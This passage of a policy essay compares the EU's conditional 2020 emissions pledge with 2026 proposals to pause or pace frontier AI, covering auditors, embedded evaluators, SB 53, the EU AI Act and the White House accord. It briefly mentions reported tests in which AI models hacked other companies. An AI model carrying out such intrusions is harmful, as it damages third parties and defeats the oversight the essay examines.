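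The EU itself judged whether the others' efforts were comparable. European law required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to report within three months of the EU signing a suitable international agreement. The member governments and the European Parliament would then have had to pass new legislation. In 2009 the Commission suggested four measures for comparing countries: income per head, emissions per unit of GDP, past trends in emissions, and population growth. Each measure favours different countries, and governments never agreed on how to combine them.

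By early 2010, after the Copenhagen climate conference had failed to produce a binding treaty, several rich countries had made offers that depended on others:

| Party | Cut by 2020 | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20%, or 30% from 1990 | The 30%: comparable efforts by others |
| Japan | 25% from 1990 | A fair framework that included all major economies |
| Australia | 5%, or up to 25% from 2000 | Anything above 5%: the strength of the global deal |
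| United States | About 17% from 2005 | Expected legislation in Congress |
| Canada | 17% from 2005 | Alignment with the final American target |

The American offer was only about 4% below 1990 levels, which was hard to call comparable with 30%, and the bill behind it died in the Senate that summer. Canada was waiting for the United States, and Japan and the EU were waiting for everyone else, which was the problem of the two idle promises with more parties.

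In May 2010, the Commission wrote that the conditions for a 30% cut were "clearly not met". It also reported that the recession had made the cuts much cheaper. It estimated that the 20% target would cost €48 billion a year by 2020, down from €70 billion, and that 30% would cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than governments had originally been willing to accept for 20%. The British, French and German environment ministers argued for going to 30% anyway. Poland and much of heavy industry opposed this, and the EU stayed at 20%.

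The offer was also too small to change other countries' minds. It amounted to 10% of the EU's 1990 emissions, or roughly 1% of the world's emissions at the time. An American senator from a coal state would not have voted for a carbon price in return for a cut that small.

In 2020, the EU's emissions were more than 30% below their 1990 level. The pandemic caused part of this drop, but emissions were already about a quarter below the 1990 level in 2019. The EU had therefore spent a decade using a 30% cut as a bargaining chip, and it nearly made that cut without committing to it. The unconditional 20% target did more good, because the EU could write it into law at once and companies could plan for it. The EU later promised to cut emissions by at least 55% by 2030 whatever others did.

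A more independent judge might not have changed the result. In 2014, Australia's Climate Change Authority, an official advisory body, found that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met and recommended a cut of at least 15%, but the government kept to 5%.

### The AI debate of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's CEO, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

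This is very close to the prisoner's dilemma described above. The signatories requested tools for verifying and governing a slowdown, which the game would require. But they didn't promise to do anything once the tools existed, so a government could build them and no company would be obliged to use them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

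In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-part plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to giving evaluators access.

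Like the EU's offer, the plan combines a modest unconditional step with larger ones that depend on what others do. It improves on the EU's offer because the unconditional step also makes the conditional ones workable. Evaluators inside each company could tell competitors whether a pause was real. The larger steps are vaguer, since Amodei didn't say how many companies would have to agree or what Anthropic would do once they did.

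#### The other chief executives

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details needed working through.

Agreeing in public has some value because, in the game, each company needs to know that the other prefers a joint pause to a race, and these four had now said so. But saying so requires no sacrifice, and a company that wanted its competitors to slow down while it carried on would say the same. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made this point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing would look like a bid to have regulation written in their favour.

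Altman did match one part of the plan, the embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called them a great idea, said OpenAI would follow suit, and said the company needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Anthropic took a step and its closest competitor promised the same step within days, which is a small success for going first. But this was an easy case, because letting in evaluators is far less of a sacrifice than stopping a training run, and anyone can see whether they have arrived.

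Meta's Mark Zuckerberg refused to join. He held that each company is responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He accepted that companies might pause over safety concerns, but expected customers' demand for safe products to be enough (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He also cited liability and competition, and *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that plaintiffs soon made the same argument in a lawsuit against four of Meta's rivals.

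A conditional promise can't win over someone with this view, because it works by offering each company something it prefers to a race, and Zuckerberg apparently doesn't prefer a coordinated slowdown. Market pressure might well get a company to fix a chatbot that annoys its customers, but it is much less likely to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a pandemic. Meta's refusal gives the companies that do want to slow down a reason to make their promises depend on most of the leading developers instead of all of them.

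#### The limit set by China

Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down more. He described a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible agreement with China. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

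Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If each government thinks that winning the race would be worse for it than a joint slowdown, perhaps because nobody could control the result, then the 4 in the table should be a 2 or less, and neither country gains by cheating. Each still needs to believe that the other sees it the same way, because stopping alone is still the worst outcome. Exchanging promises and inspections can achieve much more in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

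People often object to a conditional AI pause with an argument that only applies to a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China both pause, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter admits that there are real reasons to worry about a conditional pause, including that China might refuse, or agree and then secretly cheat.

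### Should anyone stop first?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports a mutual pause but argued against stopping alone in *Against SURA*, an essay from autumn 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander defines its supporters as thinking that safety-minded companies must stop whether or not they expect the race to continue without them, that their employees should quit, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if China doesn't (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

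Alexander compares two plans. Plan A, a global pause, would be best but probably won't happen. In Plan C, the fallback, the most safety-minded companies stay ahead, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe before anyone catches up. Plan C is no longer possible if those companies have already stopped and their best people have left. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces a later reply in which Alexander compared unilateral stopping to a country giving up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

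The game supports Alexander's argument against a company stopping permanently and unconditionally, because its competitors then get their best outcome and have no reason to follow. The EU case also supports this a little, since Europe's unconditional emissions cut didn't lead the United States to pass a climate law.

Plan C has problems too. It needs a lead, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when the time comes to use it. From outside, it also looks the same as racing. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that it amounts to the familiar argument that "we" are the good side and must therefore get there first, and asks what would happen if everyone reasoned this way. In the game, two companies that each plan to win first and pause later will both choose "continue" today. Each will see the other do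 it, which makes a later promise to pause harder to believe.

#### Irving's pause that lapses

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. If no other company joins, it resumes training.

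The last step changes the competitor's incentives. A competitor that ignores a permanent pause gets 4 every month. If it ignores a pause that lapses, it gets 4 a month for a short time and then 2. If it joins, it gets 3 a month for as long as the pause lasts. So it has a reason to join, as it would under a conditional promise, and it no longer has to wonder whether the first company means what it says.

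Some invented odds show how much this matters. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that someone might see an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic stays in the race, and only 60% if it leaves the race to others. Add the assumption that a joint pause would raise the chance to 95%, and let *p* be the probability that the others follow. Stopping for good then beats staying in the race only if:

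0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) > 0.80

This requires *p* to be above 57%. Suppose instead that Anthropic pauses briefly and resumes if nobody follows, and that the lost time lowers its chance from 80% to 78%. Replacing 0.60 with 0.78 reduces the required probability to about 12%. Someone who agreed with Alexander about everything else could still favour a trial pause if they thought it had a one in five chance of working.

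The deadline is the weak point. A company that has stopped will be under pressure to restart early, and supporters of the pause will want it to wait a little longer. If competitors expect an extension, they will go on collecting their 4. The company should therefore publish the end date, and what it would count as joining, on the first day. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 had a minimum length but no terms on which competitors could extend it, so it didn't test Irving's plan.

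#### Why conditional promises are harder than they look

If governments can't agree on a global pause, Alexander's second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to work out a pause among themselves. This sounds easier than asking one of them to stop, because no company risks anything until the others have agreed. Irving disagrees, because a company that pauses unilaterally only has to know what it is doing itself. To keep a conditional promise, it has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do.

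The EU's experience strongly supports Irving. Its governments had expert staff, public data on every country's emissions and years to think, and they still never settled what "comparable" meant. AI companies know much less about each other. It is harder to find out whether a competitor has stopped improving its models, or has only stopped announcing new ones, than to find out how much coal a country burns.

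Irving's plan doesn't avoid this difficulty altogether, because when the trial ends, the company still has to decide whether the others have done enough. But by then it can see how they responded, and it has shown what a pause looks like. A wrong decision also does less harm. If the company mistakenly concludes that nobody followed, it has lost a few weeks and the race resumes as before.

### Building the brakes, or using them now

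*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) focuses more on whether anyone *could* stop if they had to. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues for "building the brakes", which means giving governments and companies the option to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. People who disagree about the danger today could support this, much as Karnofsky hoped they would support if-then commitments.

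Carlsmith also acknowledges ways verification could fail. The most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips from a small group of suppliers, so inspectors can count the chips. But better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, and research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. The longer a pause lasts, the more a cheater could achieve with whatever chips the inspectors had missed. In the game, B's payoff of 4 from cheating would grow over time, and the six months available to catch B would shrink.

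An agreement that only stops progress is simpler than one that also decides when progress may resume. To approve the next model safely, an international body might have to see the algorithms and other secrets of the companies it was checking, and the countries involved may not trust each other enough to allow that. Carlsmith also worries that restraint could concentrate power in whoever runs the system or give authoritarian governments an advantage. These are reasons to design the restraints carefully, but Carlsmith still concludes that people should try hard to build them.

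Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. The group would support resuming development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. It thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so no country can do it alone.

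This is Irving's plan applied to countries instead of companies. It addresses the main weakness of the EU's offer, which required so little sacrifice from Europe that it didn't show commitment. Others would believe a country that stopped its most valuable industry.

The difficulty is how long negotiations can take. Nearly three years passed between the EU's offer and the Copenhagen conference, which failed. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States paused fully during nearly three years of treaty talks, it would lose its lead well before they ended. Negotiators could aim first for something small and quick to check, such as a shared count of the largest training runs, or the United States could slow down instead of stopping during the talks. Either would weaken the signal but let the country sustain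 it for longer.

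## Who decides whether the condition is met, and what can the law enforce?

The safety frameworks mostly let the developer decide when its promise to stop applies, whether it promised to stop alone or together with its competitors. A board, an auditor or a government could decide instead. Recent laws in Europe and the United States have begun to limit what a developer can do with a promise it has published.

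### Five possible judges

A company's managers are the best-informed and most powerful judges of whether the condition is met. They see the test results first, and the CEO can stop a training run the same day. But they answer to investors for the cost of stopping, and many own shares.

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss the CEO, though it relies mostly on managers for information. The board's Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI has an unusually explicit power to halt a model's release, even if the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this power with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The committee still depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it when a release may need to be halted.

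An outside auditor owns no shares in the company but usually wants to be hired again next year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues used an experiment to measure the effect of this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to test their pollution. Auditors working under the usual system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent retests found that 59% did.

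For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Rechecking is harder for AI safeguards, because no instrument measures whether they are "sufficient". But a second team could attack the same safeguards to see whether it gets through where the first team didn't.

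Evaluators embedded in a company see more than a visiting auditor does, and Anthropic has promised them ongoing access much like an employee's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this will work without legal backing. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If the company does, they depend on it, but if someone else pays them a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

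METR, which takes no payment for this work, avoids the first problem but not the second. Karpf also quotes a critic who complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The critic is right, but METR's findings may still have had an effect. Five days after METR published its reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold, although nobody outside the company knows whether the reports were the reason.

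Nuclear regulation offers an answer to both of Karpf's worries about money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and recovers the cost through fees on the industry, but plant owners can't choose or dismiss the inspectors. The commission moves inspectors to other sites after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

US law gives regulators little power to inspect or stop AI models, but the federal government has held models back anyway. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited where Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. LawAI, a legal research group, objects to officials using powers that are of doubtful legality and weren't designed for frontier AI, without giving the company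 due process. The public also has reason to worry, because if officials don't have to publish a standard or give reasons, nobody can tell whether they based a decision on the model's danger or on its developer's friends in government.

| Judge | What it can see | Who pays it | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Everything | The company | Yes |
| Board | What managers report and what it asks for | The company | Yes |
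| Outside auditor | What the contract or the law covers | Usually the company | Only if the contract or the law says so |
| Embedded evaluators | Nearly what an employee sees | Varies; METR takes no payment | No, but they can report |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Taxpayers or industry fees | In the EU, yes; in California, it has to sue |

### What a developer owes under its own framework

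California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. Such a developer can therefore break the law by ignoring a fallback duty in its framework.

The developer still chooses what the duty is. SB 53 requires its framework to describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and decides on a release, but doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards. The developer can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require it to hold back a dangerous model. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

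California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 by passing a bill that would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in its RAISE Act in 2025, but the governor had it removed before the law was final. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 also became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The final RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law.

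There is a reasonable case for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own practices because they have most of the expertise, while government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. The report adds that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, also considers compulsory transparency the right start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could.

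European law requires more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks under the EU's AI Act. Most have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers that sign this chapter must write and carry out a framework, and send new versions to the EU's AI Office with a record of what changed and why. They also agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The developer judges the risks by its own criteria, as in its voluntary framework, but here an official can see and challenge its reasoning. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to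 test models itself, order safeguards, take a model off the market and impose fines.

The code requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one with a good safety record, or the signatory has made a real search for qualified evaluators, found none and told the AI Office. This is much stricter than OpenAI's promise to use outside testers "when available and feasible", because a signatory must search before it can claim that no evaluators were available.

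| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force; the Commission can impose fines |
| Must a company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| May it rewrite the framework? | Yes, with public reasons within 30 days | Yes, much as in California | Yes, with reasons to the AI Office |
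| Must it ever hold a model back? | No | No | Under the code, if it finds the risk unacceptable and can't reduce it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's authority over unreleased models is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover tests in which models hacked other companies. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over such incidents, starting as soon as that month.

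California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on November 15. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). No court has ruled on this yet. If the state wins, developers will risk legal consequences for how they handle unreleased models, which is where most of the frameworks are weakest.

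### The reward for writing less

Suppose one developer promises to release a model only after experts have spent 100 hours failing to break its safeguards, and another promises only "appropriate testing". Both release their models after 60 hours of testing. Under a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks, only the first has broken the law, although both models were tested for the same time. Such a law would probably lead companies' lawyers to recommend vaguer commitments.

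An early dispute under SB 53 concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by skipping safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Whichever side was right, OpenAI could use the vagueness of its own wording to contest a fine.

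Three months later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, which omits the explicit duty to halt development found in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. In December 2025, Anthropic had similarly published a compliance framework for California while continuing to call its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

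This fits the theory that companies promise less when their promises become enforceable, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping the pause, including ambiguous tests and reckless competitors, and those problems existed before the law. Its rewrite also added detailed Risk Reports, which a company trying to say as little as possible wouldn't have added. The EU code limits how much companies can cut from their frameworks by listing what a framework must contain.

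Moving a promise into a voluntary document doesn't fully protect a company from legal liability. SB 53 bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore be breaking the law if it advertised a duty to halt while secretly planning to ignore it, though probably not if it intended to keep the promise and later changed its mind.

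Lawmakers could reduce companies' incentive to shrink their promises by setting a minimum and letting companies promise more. Promises could not shrink below that minimum, but any promise above it would still carry a legal risk. The law would therefore also have to treat a company that narrowly misses an ambitious goal better than one that never set a goal.

### Broken promises under consumer law

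The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a promise without an AI-specific law, because it polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It has used this power for years against companies that broke their privacy policies. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The settlement included an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

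The two steps matter because a first offence of this kind usually brings an order but no fine. If AI developers were treated the same way, the main effect of a first broken promise would be to expose them to fines for a second. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, those fines might come too late.

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry hasn't established that either company broke the law.

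Deception law fits fallback duties awkwardly. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. Many people choose a chatbot without reading its developer's plans for managing biological weapons risks, and the victims of a pandemic may not be customers. If a developer says its framework may change, it is also harder to argue that a change misled anyone. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, an education company that loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. But those customers had provided their data in reliance on the old terms, and few users of an AI model could show similar reliance.

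Investors may be better placed to enforce these commitments, because American securities law makes a company that sells shares to the public liable for material falsehoods in the documents it files for the sale. This may be why Anthropic's most candid statement about its research threshold appeared in its prospectus. But investors' lawsuits would be over lost money, and a company can protect itself by warning them of a danger without doing anything to reduce it.

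### Comply or explain

A law can require a company to explain why it departs from a standard, even if the law can't define good safeguards. Britain has governed its listed companies this way since the 1990s. Its corporate governance code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chairman and chief executive. A company can ignore the recommendation if it publishes an explanation, and shareholders decide whether to accept the explanation.

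*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose steadily, until more than half of the companies followed the whole code. But companies gave no reason for roughly one in six departures from the code, and many of their other explanations used standard phrases that could have applied to any firm. The paper concludes that shareholders weren't monitoring the explanations effectively.

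Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li found in 2006 that investors seemed to judge departures from the code by financial performance, and put up with a company that kept ignoring it if the shares were doing well. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, where a developer that skips a safeguard and releases early may have excellent financial results for years before anything goes wrong.

Arcot and Bruno's *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007) makes a better case for the approach. Companies that departed from the code and gave a genuine, specific reason performed better than those that simply complied. This doesn't show that departing from the code helped them, since good companies may just write good explanations. But it suggests that a rule without exceptions would have forced some well-run firms into arrangements that didn't suit them, and that an informative reason helps identify those firms.

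Later studies found the same weakness elsewhere. In a 2009 study for the European Commission, over 60% of the explanations examined across the EU were judged insufficient. Reggy Hooghiemstra and Hans van Ees (2011) found that Dutch companies tended to give similar reasons for similar departures, even though the system is meant to let each firm fit the rules to its own circumstances. In 2013 David Seidl, Paul Sanderson and John Roberts classified more than 700 departures by British and German companies. Some companies gave a reason specific to their situation, while others only described what they had done or argued that the code was wrong.

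In 2014 the Commission recommended what an explanation should contain. A company should:

- describe how it departed from the code and why;
- describe how it made the decision;
- say when it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary;
- describe what it is doing instead, and how this achieves the same aim.

The Commission's list would be a good set of requirements for an AI developer that changes its framework or misses a safeguard. SB 53 requires only a "justification" for a material change. Under the list, OpenAI would have to say who decided to lower a safeguard, when it would restore the safeguard and what protected the public in the meantime.

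Even a good explanation has little effect unless someone who reads it can act on it. British shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares, yet they mostly ignored the explanations they read. The public can't vote at an AI company's annual meeting, and the people who can vote benefit from early releases. An official who could demand a better explanation by a deadline, and suspend the departure until it arrived, would have more effect than thousands of readers without those powers.

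### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases most of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls:

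1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The accord therefore includes three of the judges described above, but it doesn't give the auditor power to stop a model. The auditor's job is also limited to checking whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which mainly means comparing them with the company's own intentions. If a company intended its filters to block half of all dangerous requests, for example, it would pass if they blocked half.

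The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed sets no fallback obligation for a company that hires no auditor or ignores the one it has. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

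Companies often make such promises when a law may be coming. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had reported on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block models and override state AI laws. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analysed this kind of bargain for pollution in 1998. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. If a voluntary programme would prevent the law, the company should accept one that costs up to 40. The programme may be weaker than the law, but the public gets it sooner and for certain. If the chance of a law later falls to 10%, the company has a reason to spend only up to 10, so a voluntary promise made under such a threat is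 most reliable while the threat lasts.

The government later added dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that after a December meeting with the administration's AI task force, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has found anything.

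Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The board's value would depend on whether it could see the auditors' reports and act on them.

### Proposals for a power to say no

Amodei has asked for more than the accord contains. In June 2026 he proposed giving independent auditors what SiliconANGLE (2026) called effective veto power. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations, and wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strict.

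In November Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit the speed of research enough to stop AI from fully taking over AI improvement, and it would govern the overall pace of frontier development.

He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, he adds that obeying the law should not shield a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Keeping that liability would help with the problem of companies writing less, because a developer that did only what the law required could still lose in court if it had failed to take reasonable care.

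Karpf distrusts Amodei because he thinks Amodei consistently proposes rules that favor Anthropic, such as requiring everyone to adopt practices Anthropic already has. This is a reason to check the details, but a rule that helps Anthropic can still be a good one. If Anthropic already gives evaluators access, requiring its competitors to do the same removes one of the disadvantages of having gone first.

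By early December, Congress had three serious AI bills before it and had passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
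| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators embedded in companies | Set safety standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |

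The SAFE AI Act would combine features that the five judges have separately. Its evaluators would work inside the company, the government would pay them, and an official could act on what they found. They would also test models before internal use, which the accord doesn't promise. Most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt.

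Enforcement depends heavily on what happens when the evaluator is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier proposal for compulsory government tests. Under that proposal, the evaluator couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. If testers needed eight weeks and the deadline was six, the model could be released before testing was finished, so companies would gain from an understaffed regulator.

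Congress's waste-disposal ban did the opposite, giving companies a reason to want the regulator to finish on time. The MONITOR Act's licences would have the same effect, since developers couldn't release a model without approval. But a badly funded office could hold up every company at once, and Congress might respond by weakening the law. Developer fees could pay for enough testers to prevent this.

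### Should an unconvinced auditor trigger the halt?

Many of these plans rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a version in which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model. If the auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

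Westover argues that this trigger would come too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as expected. A company can also do harm without deploying anything. For example, its research may produce better training methods that a thief could use to build a dangerous model elsewhere. And a promise to stop later does little for coordination, because other companies and countries can't tell whether the company means it and may not have time to join when it does stop.

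His other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and they would probably approve models they shouldn't. Companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Vague standards could also let auditors favour some companies over others. If a test can lead to a halt, companies also have a reason to run fewer revealing tests.

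He would rather limit research by fixed rules until risk assessment improves. One rule would ban using any model for AI research until it is six months old. Another would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, perhaps at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Auditors can check a model's age or a company's computing use much more easily than the claim that a model is safe.

*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, published earlier in 2026, defends the approach Westover rejects. It proposes a defined safety standard, an independent audit before release, a regulator that can block models that fail, and incident reports after release. It argues that lighter rules set no binding standard and that a pause is costly and hard to achieve.

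The best reply to Westover builds on this by requiring the safety case earlier and making the company prove that its model is safe. OpenAI itself has argued that developers should document safety before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, so the first safety case could be due before deployment. The safety case could also cover theft of the company's methods. Weak science is less of a problem if the company has the burden of proof, because an auditor who can't tell whether a model is safe then has to reject it.

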